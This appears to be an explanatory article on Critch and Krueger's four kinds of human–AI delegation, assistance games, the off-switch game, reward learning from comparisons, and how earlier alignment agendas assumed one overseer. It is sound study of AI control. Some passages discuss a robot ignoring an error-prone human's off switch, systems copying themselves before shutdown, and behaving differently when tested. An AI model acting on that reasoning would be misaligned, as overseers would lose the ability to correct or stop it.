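# One AI, one overseer: the standard framing of technical alignment and the four kinds of human–AI delegation

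## What is the picture of one AI serving one overseer?

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. This definition doesn't specify how many people or systems are involved, but much of the technical work up to 2020 assumed one person who wants something and one AI system whose job is to bring it about. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treated this as one of four arrangements, since one person or many may delegate a task to one AI system or many. They thought that research on catastrophic risk from AI had concentrated on the one-to-one case, and that considering only that case could mislead.

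### Principals, delegation and alignment

A *principal* is the party on whose behalf someone or something else acts. Economists use the word for an employer, for example, who must find terms of pay that will lead an employee with his own wishes to serve the employer's profit. *Delegation* happens when a principal hands a task, and responsibility for doing it, to one or more AI systems. Critch and Krueger deliberately describe this relationship from the human side, so that their argument doesn't depend on an AI system having a point of view. They also count an institution as a single human if it is organised and united enough for an AI system to model it as one person. They say it is an open research question when a real institution meets that condition.

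The meaning of *alignment* is contested. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) defines it narrowly as getting an AI system to try to do, or to succeed in doing, what a human person or institution wants. Critch calls the first "intent alignment" and the second "impact alignment".

An AI can try to do what its overseer wants and fail, or do what the overseer wants without trying to. Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to book a quiet hotel. The assistant searches in good faith but picks one whose listing omits the building site next door. Better information would have fixed the problem. Now suppose the assistant steers every customer to whichever hotel pays the highest commission, and this week that hotel happens to be quiet. The traveller sleeps well, but only by luck, and an assistant that became better at finding commissions would serve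 her no better. Much alignment research focuses on getting systems to try, roughly because more knowledge and skill help a system that is already trying to do what its overseer wants. However, nobody has a settled test for what a neural network is "trying" to do, and "what the traveller wants" is also imprecise.

"Alignment" can also mean, more widely, that AI technology as a whole develops, and that people use it, in ways broadly in keeping with human values. Critch thinks this goal is important enough to deserve its own name, and suggests "global alignment", "civilizational alignment" and "universal AI alignment". He doesn't use "alignment" alone in this sense because technical writers usually mean the narrower one. His report with Krueger, from a few months earlier, used the word more loosely, allowing alignment with "a human, an institution, or humanity as a whole". In the narrow sense,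 a system is always aligned *with someone*, and the wording already suggests a single someone.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical model of the relationship between a principal and a machine, which later papers mostly call the *assistance game*. The model grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine watches a person act and works out which reward function (a rule that gives each outcome a score) would explain the behaviour. An obvious flaw in this method is that a robot that watches someone fetch coffee could end up wanting coffee itself. A subtler flaw is that a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows where the spare beans are or what to do when the pot boils dry.

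So the assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the human's reward. It runs as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state of the world, s, and a parameter θ that encodes what the human wants. The human sees θ. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over the values θ might have.
2. Both players see s and choose their actions, a_H for the human and a_R for the robot.
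3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and each sees what the other did.
4. The world moves to a new state, which depends on the old state and both actions, and the players return to step 2.

The solution is the pair of strategies that earns the largest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Because the human and robot share a reward that only the human knows, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn without being told to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the robot with the employee in economic models, who has desires of his own. Their robot has none, so misalignment comes entirely from its ignorance of θ. This assumes that engineers can give a robot the aim "maximise this person's reward, whatever it turns out to be", and doing so may be a good part of the difficulty with real systems.

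An example from the same paper shows why the robot gains by waiting. The human wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, but the robot doesn't know θ and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If it has to act immediately, its best choice is 50 of each, which is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 of one item is worth 45 on average.

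Now the human goes first. She can make only two items, so her output hardly matters in itself, but the robot can learn something about θ from it. Suppose she makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between.

| The human makes | Robot's average estimate of θ | Robot's best choice | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1/6 | 90 staples | 75 |
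| One of each | 1/2 | 50 of each | 50 |
| Two paperclips | 5/6 | 90 paperclips | 75 |

Each row is equally likely, so the robot that watches the human first averages about 66.7, while the robot that does not averages 50. A robot that knew θ would average about 67.8, so seeing one small action by the human helps the robot nearly as much as knowing θ.

The human also has to consider how the robot will interpret her choice. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. But a robot that took this as a straightforward sign of her preference would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this case to prove that acting exactly as she would alone is not, in general, the best way for a person to teach the robot.

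The formula represents one human by a single θ, a single player who sees it, and a single a_H. It represents one AI by a single a_R, chosen based on a single set of beliefs. A second person would bring a second θ, and the model would then need a rule for weighing the two, which R has no place for. A second robot would bring its own action and beliefs, and it would matter what the robots could tell each other.

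These restrictions also make the mathematics tractable. In general, finding the best joint plan for two players who see different things takes an amount of computation that grows doubly exponentially. The assistance game can be reduced to a problem with a single decision-maker because θ is the only private information and both players want the same thing. People with competing aims would break both conditions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot serving a group of such people as an interesting extension but do not develop the idea.

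### Waiting at the off switch

The same four researchers reduced the idea to one decision in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot with some action in mind can act straight away, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to press the off switch.

Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting straight away is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and leaves the off switch within the human's reach, and she knows what she wants, she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, 4 more than acting straight away. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational human, waiting never does worse than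 the alternatives and does strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The value of waiting depends on how well the human judges. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e, which falls below 2 once she errs more than 40% of the time. Beyond that point, a robot devoted to her interests does better by ignoring her. The paper uses a more refined model of error, in which people slip less often when more is at stake, and finds the same tension. A robot already certain of what she wants has no reason to defer to her if she ever errs. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch.

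They list adding "a second human" as a possible complication. They also remark that, at the extreme, the human could stand for the whole human race and the robot for all AI systems put together. So the "one human" in these models need not be an individual, but the models do require a single utility function on the human side. A reader who lets the human stand for humanity therefore assumes that humanity has a single utility function.

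Recent work still uses this one-to-one setup. *AssistanceZero* (2025) increases the number of possible goals from about ten in earlier experiments to about 10^400, but keeps one human and one assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change from round to round, but at any moment there is still one person with one θ.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

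The assistance game is mostly a tool for thinking. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that came into practical use, is simpler. The one-to-one picture is harder to spot in it because many people take part.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents on tasks for which nobody can write down a reward function, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. The system shows a person two video clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asks which is better. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict the answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the agent to score well according to the reward model, and the agent's new behaviour supplies clips for further comparisons. About an hour of human time was enough to teach the backflip.

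The reward model gives each clip or text a score r, and the link between scores and choices is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If A and B score the same, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 50%. If A leads by one point, the chance is about 73%, and if it leads by two, about 88%. Training adjusts r to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, and chess ratings work in much the same way. It was later applied to language models, where A and B are two responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still presents it as the canonical reward model and describes the comparisons as those of "a judge".

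In the 2017 experiments, the judges were hired contractors. Each received a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and for each task they compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. The set-up nonetheless refers to "a human overseer", and each stored record contains two clips and a verdict but not who gave it. The formula also treats the raters as one human, because r has no subscript for the rater. If seven contractors in ten prefer A, the model fits the same score gap as it would for one person who picks A seven times in ten, so it can't distinguish disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency. Adding the subscript is not hard in principle, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate reward function to each user.

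The picture has "one AI" because A and B are both pieces of behaviour from the system in training, and r scores them without reference to what any other AI system is doing at the time. This omission is harmless for a simulated backflip but more serious for a system that will routinely bargain or share a road with others.

Christiano and colleagues note that their method is a special case of the assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. Both therefore picture one AI serving one overseer, although the assistance game includes her as an explicit player, while Christiano and colleagues use a pool of contractors in her place.

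### Where the taxonomy came from

Andrew Critch and David Krueger, who set out the four arrangements, had both worked in these traditions. Critch, a mathematician, was a research scientist at Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Russell is one of the inventors of the assistance game. Krueger was at the Mila institute in Montreal and had co-written a research agenda on aligning agents through reward modelling.

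Their report, dated June 2020, is about *existential safety*, by which they mean keeping AI technology from causing human extinction. It covers 29 directions for technical research and explains how each might help, what existing work it could build on, and what harm might follow if someone misapplied it. Critch and Krueger do not argue that extinction is likely, and they do not rank the directions. They wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in the danger and wanted to know what technical work on it could look like. They said they knew of no technical agenda at the time that discussed the possibility of extinction at length.

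Critch was blunter in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a podcast interview about the report. He suggested that a random page from one of the earlier agendas would read perfectly well as a page about building a good personal assistant. He did not mean this as a criticism, since the resemblance helped the work fit in with ordinary computer science. But a personal assistant is one machine serving one person, and the survival of the species plainly involves more people and more machines than that.

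This is also why the report is organised around delegation, as Critch and Krueger explain in a passage quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a commentary from October 2020. It is at least somewhat clear what it means for one AI system to be aligned with one person, but much less clear what alignment with several people at once should mean, or whether a group of AI systems counts as aligned when each serves its own user or only when the group as a whole does what people want. Delegation avoids this problem because one can say who handed which task to which systems before deciding whether the result was good.

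## What are the four kinds of delegation?

Two numbers give the basic shape of any delegation: how many people hand over the task, and how many AI systems receive it. Critch and Krueger ask only whether each number is one or more than one, which leaves four cases:

- In *single/single* delegation, one human stakeholder delegates to one AI system.
- In *single/multi* delegation, one human stakeholder delegates to several AI systems.
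- In *multi/single* delegation, several human stakeholders delegate to one AI system.
- In *multi/multi* delegation, several human stakeholders delegate to several AI systems.

A *stakeholder* here is a person who delegates, or an institution that acts enough like one. The human side always comes first in the name. The order matters because "single/multi" and "multi/single" look alike but raise quite different problems.

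### One payments assistant in four settings

Suppose Mara owns a bakery and gives an AI assistant access to the business account so that it can pay her suppliers. This is single/single delegation. The assistant might misread an invoice, fall for a forged one, or pay the flour mill three weeks early because Mara told it to pay promptly. These are real problems, but Mara's wishes alone determine whether a payment was right.

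The bakery grows, and Mara adds a second assistant to order ingredients and a third to move spare cash into savings. She is now in the single/multi case. One Monday the account holds £10,000. The payments assistant spends £6,000 settling an invoice early to earn a discount, while the ordering assistant spends £5,000 on a cheap lot of flour. Mara would have been happy with either decision alone, but together they overdraw the account by £1,000. Both assistants understood her, but nobody had worked out how the assistants should share the money.

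In multi/single delegation, several people share one assistant, as would happen if Mara took on two partners, Ben and Chloe, with an equal say. Ben wants to pay suppliers the day an invoice arrives. Mara wants to keep the cash until the due date. Chloe suspects the mill of overcharging and wants to pay it nothing until someone has checked. The assistant could understand all three perfectly and still not know what to do, because it would also need a way to combine their wishes, or a way for the partners to reach a decision.

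Finally, suppose several competing bakeries in the town each have their own payments assistant, which makes this multi/multi delegation. They all buy from the same mill, and during a shortage the mill serves whoever paid first. Mara tells her assistant to make sure she gets flour, so it pays a week ahead. A rival's assistant responds by paying two weeks ahead. Before long every bakery pays a month ahead, nobody has a better place in the queue than before, and they are all short of cash. Each assistant did what its owner asked. Mara can't solve the problem by giving her assistant better instructions, because the first bakery to stop paying early goes to the back of the queue.

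### Why "delegation" and not "alignment"

The bakery shows the difficulty with "alignment" that led Critch and Krueger to organise their work around delegation. When the three partners disagree, an assistant that does what Mara wants fails Ben. In the flour shortage, each assistant is aligned with its owner, but together they produce a result that no owner wants. In both cases, though, it is clear who gave which assistant the job of paying suppliers.

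They still use the word "misaligned", which can have a fairly clear meaning for a group even when "aligned" doesn't. People who can't agree on what a well-aligned system would do may still agree that some outcomes are worse than the status quo. All three partners, for example, would object if the assistant transferred all the money in the account to a stranger. At the scale that concerns Critch and Krueger, they call a sufficiently powerful system misaligned if deploying it would create conditions in which humanity could not survive.

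### Counting the people and the systems

The four cases depend on being able to tell one from several, and this is less simple than it sounds.

Institutions make it hard to count the human stakeholders. Mara's partnership counts as one stakeholder if the partners argue in private and then send the assistant one consistent set of instructions, because the assistant can then model them as one person. It counts as several if Ben and Mara separately send the assistant conflicting orders. The same three people can therefore move from single/single to multi/single delegation without anyone joining or leaving the business.

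Critch and Krueger define an "AI system" broadly, as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate and whoever made them. By this definition, Mara's three assistants could be one AI system. To decide when to speak of several systems, Critch and Krueger use a test that they call *operational separation*. The units must run on physically or virtually separate computing resources. A lot of information must also flow among each unit's sensors, processors and actuators (the parts through which it acts), with much narrower connections between units.

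Mara's payments assistant, for example, may have access to every invoice and bank record when it makes a decision, but receive only a short message from the ordering assistant, such as "flour ordered, £5,000". The two assistants are then separate systems. If a single process chose every payment and every order using the same records, they would be one system, even if they had different names and separate apps on Mara's phone.

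Critch and Krueger think that treating the three assistants as a single agent, and asking whether that agent serves Mara, would hide the interesting part of the problem, which is how much freedom to give each assistant and how to divide the work between them. Those choices caused the overdraft. For mathematical work, Critch and Krueger suggest the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, in which several decision-makers share one reward but each sees only part of the world and chooses its own actions. The assistance game has a similar structure, except that one of its players is the human.

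Neither test comes with a threshold, so borderline cases remain.

### Comprehension, instruction and control

Knowing who delegates to whom doesn't tell Mara what she needs in order to delegate well. Critch and Krueger name three human abilities:

- *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do.
- *Instruction* is the ability to tell the system what it should do, by whatever route. Code, training data and typed requests all count.
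- *Control* is the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation involving the system, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed.

Mara comprehends her assistant if she can predict which invoices it will pay. She instructs it by telling it to pay on the due date and never let the balance fall below £2,000. She has control if she can freeze its access to the bank when it starts paying invoices that don't exist.

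Critch and Krueger treat control separately from instruction because they think pulling the plug on a machine overrides every other channel. Freezing the bank access works even if the assistant has misunderstood everything Mara told it. They accept that pulling the plug can also be described as an instruction to stop, which the laws of physics force the machine to follow. Not all technology has such a plug; the internet, for example, has no owner who could legitimately switch it off.

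Three abilities and four kinds of delegation make twelve combinations. For each combination, the table gives one research question and the number of research directions that Critch and Krueger list.

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 directions. When a system reports 90% confidence, is it right about 90% of the time? | 3 directions. How can a system learn wishes that its user never spells out? | 4 directions. How can a system hand a task back safely when simply stopping would be dangerous? |
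| Single/multi | 4 directions. Can people understand the messages that AI systems send each other? | 4 directions. In a hierarchy of AI systems, how can people at each level answer the systems' questions? | No directions. If each system is safe to shut down alone, is it safe to shut them all down together? |
| Multi/single | 1 direction. How can a committee discuss a system without influencing its behaviour? | 3 directions. What plan will people accept when they can't agree on facts or values? | 1 direction. How can several people each hold part of the power to run a system? |
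| Multi/multi | 1 direction. How much capacity should a developer have before outsiders inspect its work? | 1 direction. How can a system serve its owner and respect the norms that other people rely on? | 2 directions. How can society stop one owner from altering a system in ways that endanger everyone? |

The question about confidence is the easiest to test. Critch and Krueger give the example of a man who sells investments. He claims that each has a more than 95% chance of doubling in value, but only 65% of them do. A buyer who knows his record should ignore the figure the next time he claims 99%. Mara could check her assistant the same way, by counting how many of the invoices it marked "95% likely to be genuine" really were. If about 95% were, she can have the assistant pay the invoices it rates as very likely to be genuine and ask her about the rest.

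Single/multi control is the only combination for which Critch and Krueger describe problems but no research directions. One problem is that shutdown procedures that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. A hospital can manage if one doctor is out sick, but not if all of them are. Another is that a shutdown may only partly work. Taking off is routine for a pilot, but extremely dangerous if the air traffic controllers have all stopped work. In the bakery, if Mara switches off the payments assistant and the ordering assistant carries on, she will keep receiving flour that nobody is paying for. It is also unclear what "shut down" should mean if a system can first copy its code to another system.

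Two of the research directions for multi/single delegation conflict. Suppose Ben and Chloe want to discuss replacing the assistant. They may hold back if they think it will find out and behave differently, so Critch and Krueger want committees to have privacy from the systems they oversee. The first protections are locked doors and good computer security. As a safeguard against leaks, Critch and Krueger suggest borrowing from research on discrimination, where engineers try to prevent a person's race, for example, from affecting a program's decision about them. A similar constraint could keep the assistant's behaviour from depending on a private conversation even if it had a transcript. Yet the assistant would serve the partners better if it could predict what they would decide after a long meeting, which requires a model of how they deliberate. Critch and Krueger also list building such models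 as a research direction, but they don't resolve the conflict.

The multi/multi question about inspection concerns what Critch and Krueger call *prepotent* AI, meaning AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of humans could then stop. They want to know what data, communication bandwidth and computing power a developer would need to build it, so that governments could require outside oversight above a certain level. American farm regulations already work this way, applying only above set amounts of land, production or stored fuel. But developers may stay just below a published threshold, as drivers do with speed limits.

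The main example given for multi/multi instruction is self-driving cars. When two meet, at least four parties are involved: two cars and two passengers. Each car has to serve its passenger well enough that they keep using the service, while respecting the other car. When thousands of cars are on the road, they also need to avoid collectively causing traffic jams. An instruction to get one passenger home quickly leaves out most of these requirements.

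### How research in one cell feeds the next

The rows add up to 12 single/single directions, 8 single/multi, 5 multi/single and 4 multi/multi. Seventeen of the 29 directions are therefore outside the one-to-one case.

These totals are a poor guide to where work is most needed, because Critch and Krueger list each direction only in the earliest place where it is useful. Research on making AI systems transparent, for example, would help in all four cases but appears only under single/single comprehension. Multi/single comprehension has only one direction of its own because most methods that help one person understand a system will also help ten people understand it.

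"Earliest" here refers to two orderings. Critch and Krueger expect discoveries about single/single delegation to help with both single/multi and multi/single, and discoveries about those to help with multi/multi. They also expect comprehension research to help with instruction, and both to help with control. In neither ordering does the earlier work replace the later work. For example, Mara will write better instructions if she knows how her assistant works, but she still has to write them.

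Together the two orderings form a *lattice*, a diagram in which arrows run from each of the twelve combinations to the ones it can help. Research in one combination can help with another if the first comes no later than the second in either ordering. So single/single comprehension can help with all eleven others, while single/multi instruction can help with single/multi control, multi/multi instruction and multi/multi control. No arrow runs between single/multi and multi/single in either direction. This seems right for the bakery, because a good way of dividing cash between three assistants won't settle an argument between three partners.

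The longest path through the lattice runs from single/single comprehension to multi/multi control, and a discovery in one of the research directions might lead from the first to the second. Critch and Krueger want a theory of *bounded rationality* that could predict which decisions are too hard for a reasoner with a given amount of computing power. This would help one person understand one system. If the theory also put a reliable upper limit on what machines could do with a given amount of computing power, people in an economy full of AI systems could keep the machines' share of that power low enough for humans to retain some control.

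Critch and Krueger claim only that the lattice captures most of these effects, and in some of their own examples, work on a later cell helps an earlier one. One single/multi research direction concerns *self-indication uncertainty*, where a system is unsure which of its possible copies it is, or whether it is in a test or the real world. They suggest that this could help with single/single control. A system that might be in a test has a reason to accept a shutdown command, because if it refuses, its developers may never deploy it and it will lose the chance to pursue its real objective. So the lattice is a useful rule of thumb about where discoveries will spread, but weak grounds for postponing work on the later cells until the earlier ones are finished.

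It also describes only the spread of knowledge, not the release of products. Critch and Krueger warn that a single/single breakthrough can do harm if people deploy it widely before anyone understands multi/multi delegation.

### The multiplicity thesis

All of this matters more because Critch and Krueger think powerful AI systems probably won't stay in single/single arrangements. Their *multiplicity thesis* is that soon after someone develops a way for one stakeholder to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will likely be incentives for more stakeholders to seek a share of control, for people to replicate the system's capabilities, or both.

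They describe four pathways, two of which lead to multi/single delegation by increasing the number of people involved. Suppose Mara and a programmer friend built the payments assistant together, and it turns out to be unexpectedly good at managing money. Outsiders who notice may want to own part of it or have a say in how it operates. The two creators may also disagree, perhaps over whether it should be allowed to make loans, which they never discussed because neither expected it to work so well. They would then be two stakeholders, although they had acted as one while little was at stake.

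The other two pathways increase the number of systems. Mara and her friend can make money by selling copies to other businesses, or a rival developer can see what the assistant does and build its own version. Both lead to multi/multi delegation, since the buyers and rivals have their own aims.

None of the four pathways stops at single/multi, but Critch and Krueger expect this case to become more common for a different, physical reason. The speed of individual processors is starting to hit limits, so engineers increasingly run many of them in parallel. The amount of information that can pass between processors is also limited, so a large enough AI system will tend to break up into operationally separate parts, even if it has a single owner who wanted only one system.

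The thesis rests more on ordinary economic reasoning about incentives than on data. It is hard to doubt for a product like a payments assistant, since software companies routinely sell copies and imitate each other. It is less certain for a system so powerful that its owners could gain more by keeping it to themselves. They might then refuse to sell copies, although rivals would have more reason to build their own and outsiders would have more reason to demand a share of control. A government could also forbid copying, or a developer could keep its methods secret for a while, but the incentives would remain. Critch and Krueger don't give a timeframe for "soon".

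Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic and a pessimistic view of a world with many stakeholders and AI systems, and decline to predict which will turn out to be right. On the optimistic view, people would manage powerful single/single systems by ordinary political means. Its supporters can point to the Montreal Protocol, the agreement against ozone-destroying CFCs that countries signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. On the pessimistic view, people would struggle to coordinate without technical solutions prepared in advance. The example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden stock market collapse that Critch and Krueger attribute to competing traders' use of algorithmic trading systems. They recommend working through the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before instability makes the solutions necessary.

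## How much early alignment research fits the picture?

Critch and Krueger claimed, cautiously, that "much" of the earlier technical work people cite as relevant to catastrophic risk from AI had focused "primarily" on single/single delegation. They give the details at the end of their report, where they compare it with five earlier research agendas.

The claim is that researchers assumed one human stakeholder and one AI system. The five agendas are much better evidence for the first part than for the second.

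### The comparison of five agendas

A research agenda sets out problems that its authors want the field to work on. These are the five, in order of publication:

- Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, set out problems in the mathematical theory of highly capable agents.
- Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, ranged from unemployment to software verification. *AI Magazine* first published the agenda in 2015, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it.
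- Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems that can cause accidents in machine learning.
- Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, covered eight research areas.
- Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed extending the method of learning a reward from human feedback to tasks too hard for people to judge unaided.

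Critch and Krueger say of four of the five agendas, in almost the same words each time, that the research directions "do not directly address" AI systems that serve multiple stakeholders. They think a reader could see the section on law and ethics in the fifth, by Russell and his co-authors, as addressing such problems. They don't mention how many AI systems any of the five agendas covers, so their comparisons are evidence only for the "one overseer" half of the claim.

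The sample is also small and not random, since Critch and Krueger picked agendas that shared themes with their own report. The latest agenda dates from 2018. Agendas are plans, and researchers may go on to do something else.

### How many people?

Leike and colleagues' agenda fits the picture, since they say they want to align "a single agent to a single user". They use the term *preference payload* for the questions this leaves out, such as whose preferences an agent should serve and how to trade off the preferences of different users. They call these questions obviously important, but argue that their method doesn't depend on the answers, because engineers could train an agent to fit whatever ethical view or legal framework people choose, given enough feedback. This is a reasonable division of labour, but somebody still has to decide whose feedback to collect and what to do when it conflicts.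 Engineers who train a reward model as if all its raters were one person make that decision by default.

Amodei and colleagues are a less clear-cut case. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office, presumably one with several people in it. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray phone, because the phone might belong to someone. Yet they describe what the robot should ideally maximise in terms of how happy "the user" would be after a few hours inspecting the result.

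Other people appear mainly in the discussion of *side effects*, the damage an agent does to things its objective leaves out. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. Penalising any change to the room would also lead the robot to stop everyone else from changing anything. Amodei and colleagues suggest that side effects are a stand-in for what really matters, harm to others, so the robot has no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. They therefore want the robot to understand all the other agents around it, including the humans, and avoid harming their interests. The main method they offer is the assistance game, which has only one human, and they think practical systems of this kind are a long way off.

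Critch and Krueger's description of this agenda is a little harsh but correct by their own definitions. Their taxonomy counts only the people who delegate, and the office workers with the vase are bystanders. In the bakery, the flour mill suffers if Mara's assistant pays late, but the mill doesn't give the assistant instructions. Her partner Ben does give it instructions, and they can conflict with hers. An AI system could be very careful about bystanders and still have no way of handling two people with an equal right to direct it.

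Russell and colleagues do consider conflicts between many people. They point out that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the manufacturers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. They ask how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage to property, and whether national standards should decide. But they list these questions under law and ethics, separately from the computer science, and want lawyers, ethicists and policymakers to help answer them. They ask society to settle the rules and don't propose a method by which one AI system could serve several people who disagree, so the agenda is at most a partial exception to a claim about *technical* research.

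Critch and Krueger quote the guiding questions of the other two agendas. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, and how to ensure it cooperates with "its programmers" as they improve its design. Taylor and colleagues ask how to align the behaviour of learning systems with the interests of "the operators". Both questions refer to a group of people, but neither accounts for members of that group wanting different things.

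### How many AI systems?

Although Leike and colleagues aim to align a single agent, their main proposal for hard tasks uses a whole series of them. They call it *recursive reward modelling*:

1. The user trains a first agent on a simple task by giving feedback on its results.
2. The first agent helps the user to evaluate a second agent, which is learning a harder task.
3. The second agent helps the user to evaluate a third, and so on.

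Suppose the user wants an agent that can write a fantasy novel. Judging each attempt would mean reading a whole book, so a helper summarises the plot, checks the spelling, follows how the characters develop and assesses the prose. These tasks are easier than writing a novel, so the user can train the helper by the same method. Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which managers only have to evaluate their own staff, while the user teaches the employees, the managers and the chief executive.

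This raises problems that don't exist with one agent. If the user forgets to have some aspect of the novel checked, the writing agent can handle it in any way. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation and another could look for gaps. They don't know whether a small mistake by an early helper would cause larger ones later, or whether the training could be set up to correct itself. These questions are about one person delegating to several AI systems. They resemble a question that Critch and Krueger list under single/multi instruction, about how people can guide a hierarchy of AI systems at every level.

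Two of Amodei and colleagues' ideas also involve several AI systems. The first is to make the reward function itself an agent, which would search for situations that the main system rates highly but a human would rate poorly. This checking agent would have to be more powerful than the system it checks, in a sense they call "somewhat subtle". The second is *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, where a top-level agent gives tasks to sub-agents and rewards them for finishing, and the sub-agents can delegate parts of their tasks to others. In a footnote, they observe that a sub-agent may fail to serve the real goals of the agent above it, just as the top-level agent may fail to serve the human's. They call the analogy intriguing but don't develop it.

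Russell and colleagues touch on the subject briefly. They write that as AI systems become more complex and join networks, they will have to manage their trust intelligently, which calls for research on how to establish trust and model reputations.

The guiding questions in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda are about "an agent". But Leike and colleagues' review of progress on the 2017 edition of that agenda includes a 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues on how computer programs can cooperate with each other.

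| Agenda | Several human stakeholders? | Several AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | No | Guiding questions concern one agent, but work on cooperating programs counts as progress |
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | In part, as questions of law and policy | Briefly, as networked systems that must manage trust |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | No, but other people appear as bystanders | Yes, as sub-agents and as a separate agent that checks rewards |
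| Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | No | Guiding question concerns "learning systems" but leaves open whether they interact |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | No, by explicit choice | Yes, as agents that help to evaluate other agents |

The answers about people for Soares and Fallenstein and for Taylor and colleagues follow Critch and Krueger's reading.

### Several copies and one judge

Two other proposals from 2018, which Leike and colleagues discuss as alternatives to their own, also have one human and several AI participants.

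In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed, two copies of an agent argue over a question by taking turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. The user then reads the transcript and picks the copy that made the most true and useful statements. In early experiments with images of handwritten digits, the debaters improved the accuracy of a classifier that could see only a few pixels. The proposal depends on the truth being easier to argue for than a lie. Leike and colleagues want evidence that this holds when the facts are hard to check, and that people can still judge well when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

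*Iterated amplification*, from Christiano and colleagues, breaks a hard question into easier ones. To estimate the number of pineapples in Denmark, a system could first estimate how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long shops and households store them. It answers each smaller question the same way and combines the results. Developers can run many copies at once and train the system to imitate how an expert reasons.

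Copies of one agent can count as several systems under Critch and Krueger's test of operational separation, which doesn't require the units to have different code. Two debaters that run separately and exchange only short statements are two systems, so debate is a case of single/multi delegation.

A defender of the original claim could reply, with some force, that the extra systems only help train or check one agent. Debate and recursive reward modelling are about getting reliable judgements out of several AI systems, and they don't address most of the problems of running several systems side by side. A better way of judging the work of each of Mara's assistants, for example, wouldn't necessarily have settled how they should share her money. Still, both methods are technical research on how one person can use many AI systems safely, so it is hard to maintain that researchers considered only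 one.

### Exceptions outside the agendas

Research on cooperation between programs fits neither half of the claim. In the basic set-up, two players each submit a program to interact on their behalf, so there are two stakeholders and two systems. Critch worked on this, and Amodei and colleagues cite a 2016 paper of his among the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studied very advanced AI. They describe that work as more philosophical than their own. Leike and colleagues regard such results as aids to intuition that can't yet be used to align a real agent. Safety researchers therefore knew about this multi/multi work, but those writing agendas for practical machine learning treated it as remote from their own.

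Other exceptions involved more than one human. Critch and Krueger cite *Servant of Many Masters*, a 2017 paper by Critch and Stuart Russell. Leike and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Seth Baum on social choice, the theory of combining many people's preferences into one decision, but they do so in the passage where they set that problem aside.

Two larger works appeared after the last of the five agendas. Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) departs from the assumption of one AI, since it describes advanced AI as a collection of services for particular tasks rather than as one general agent. Jesse Clifton's agenda on cooperation and conflict, from about the same time, departs from the assumptions of one AI and one overseer, since it deals with AI systems that act for different parties and may end up in costly conflict.

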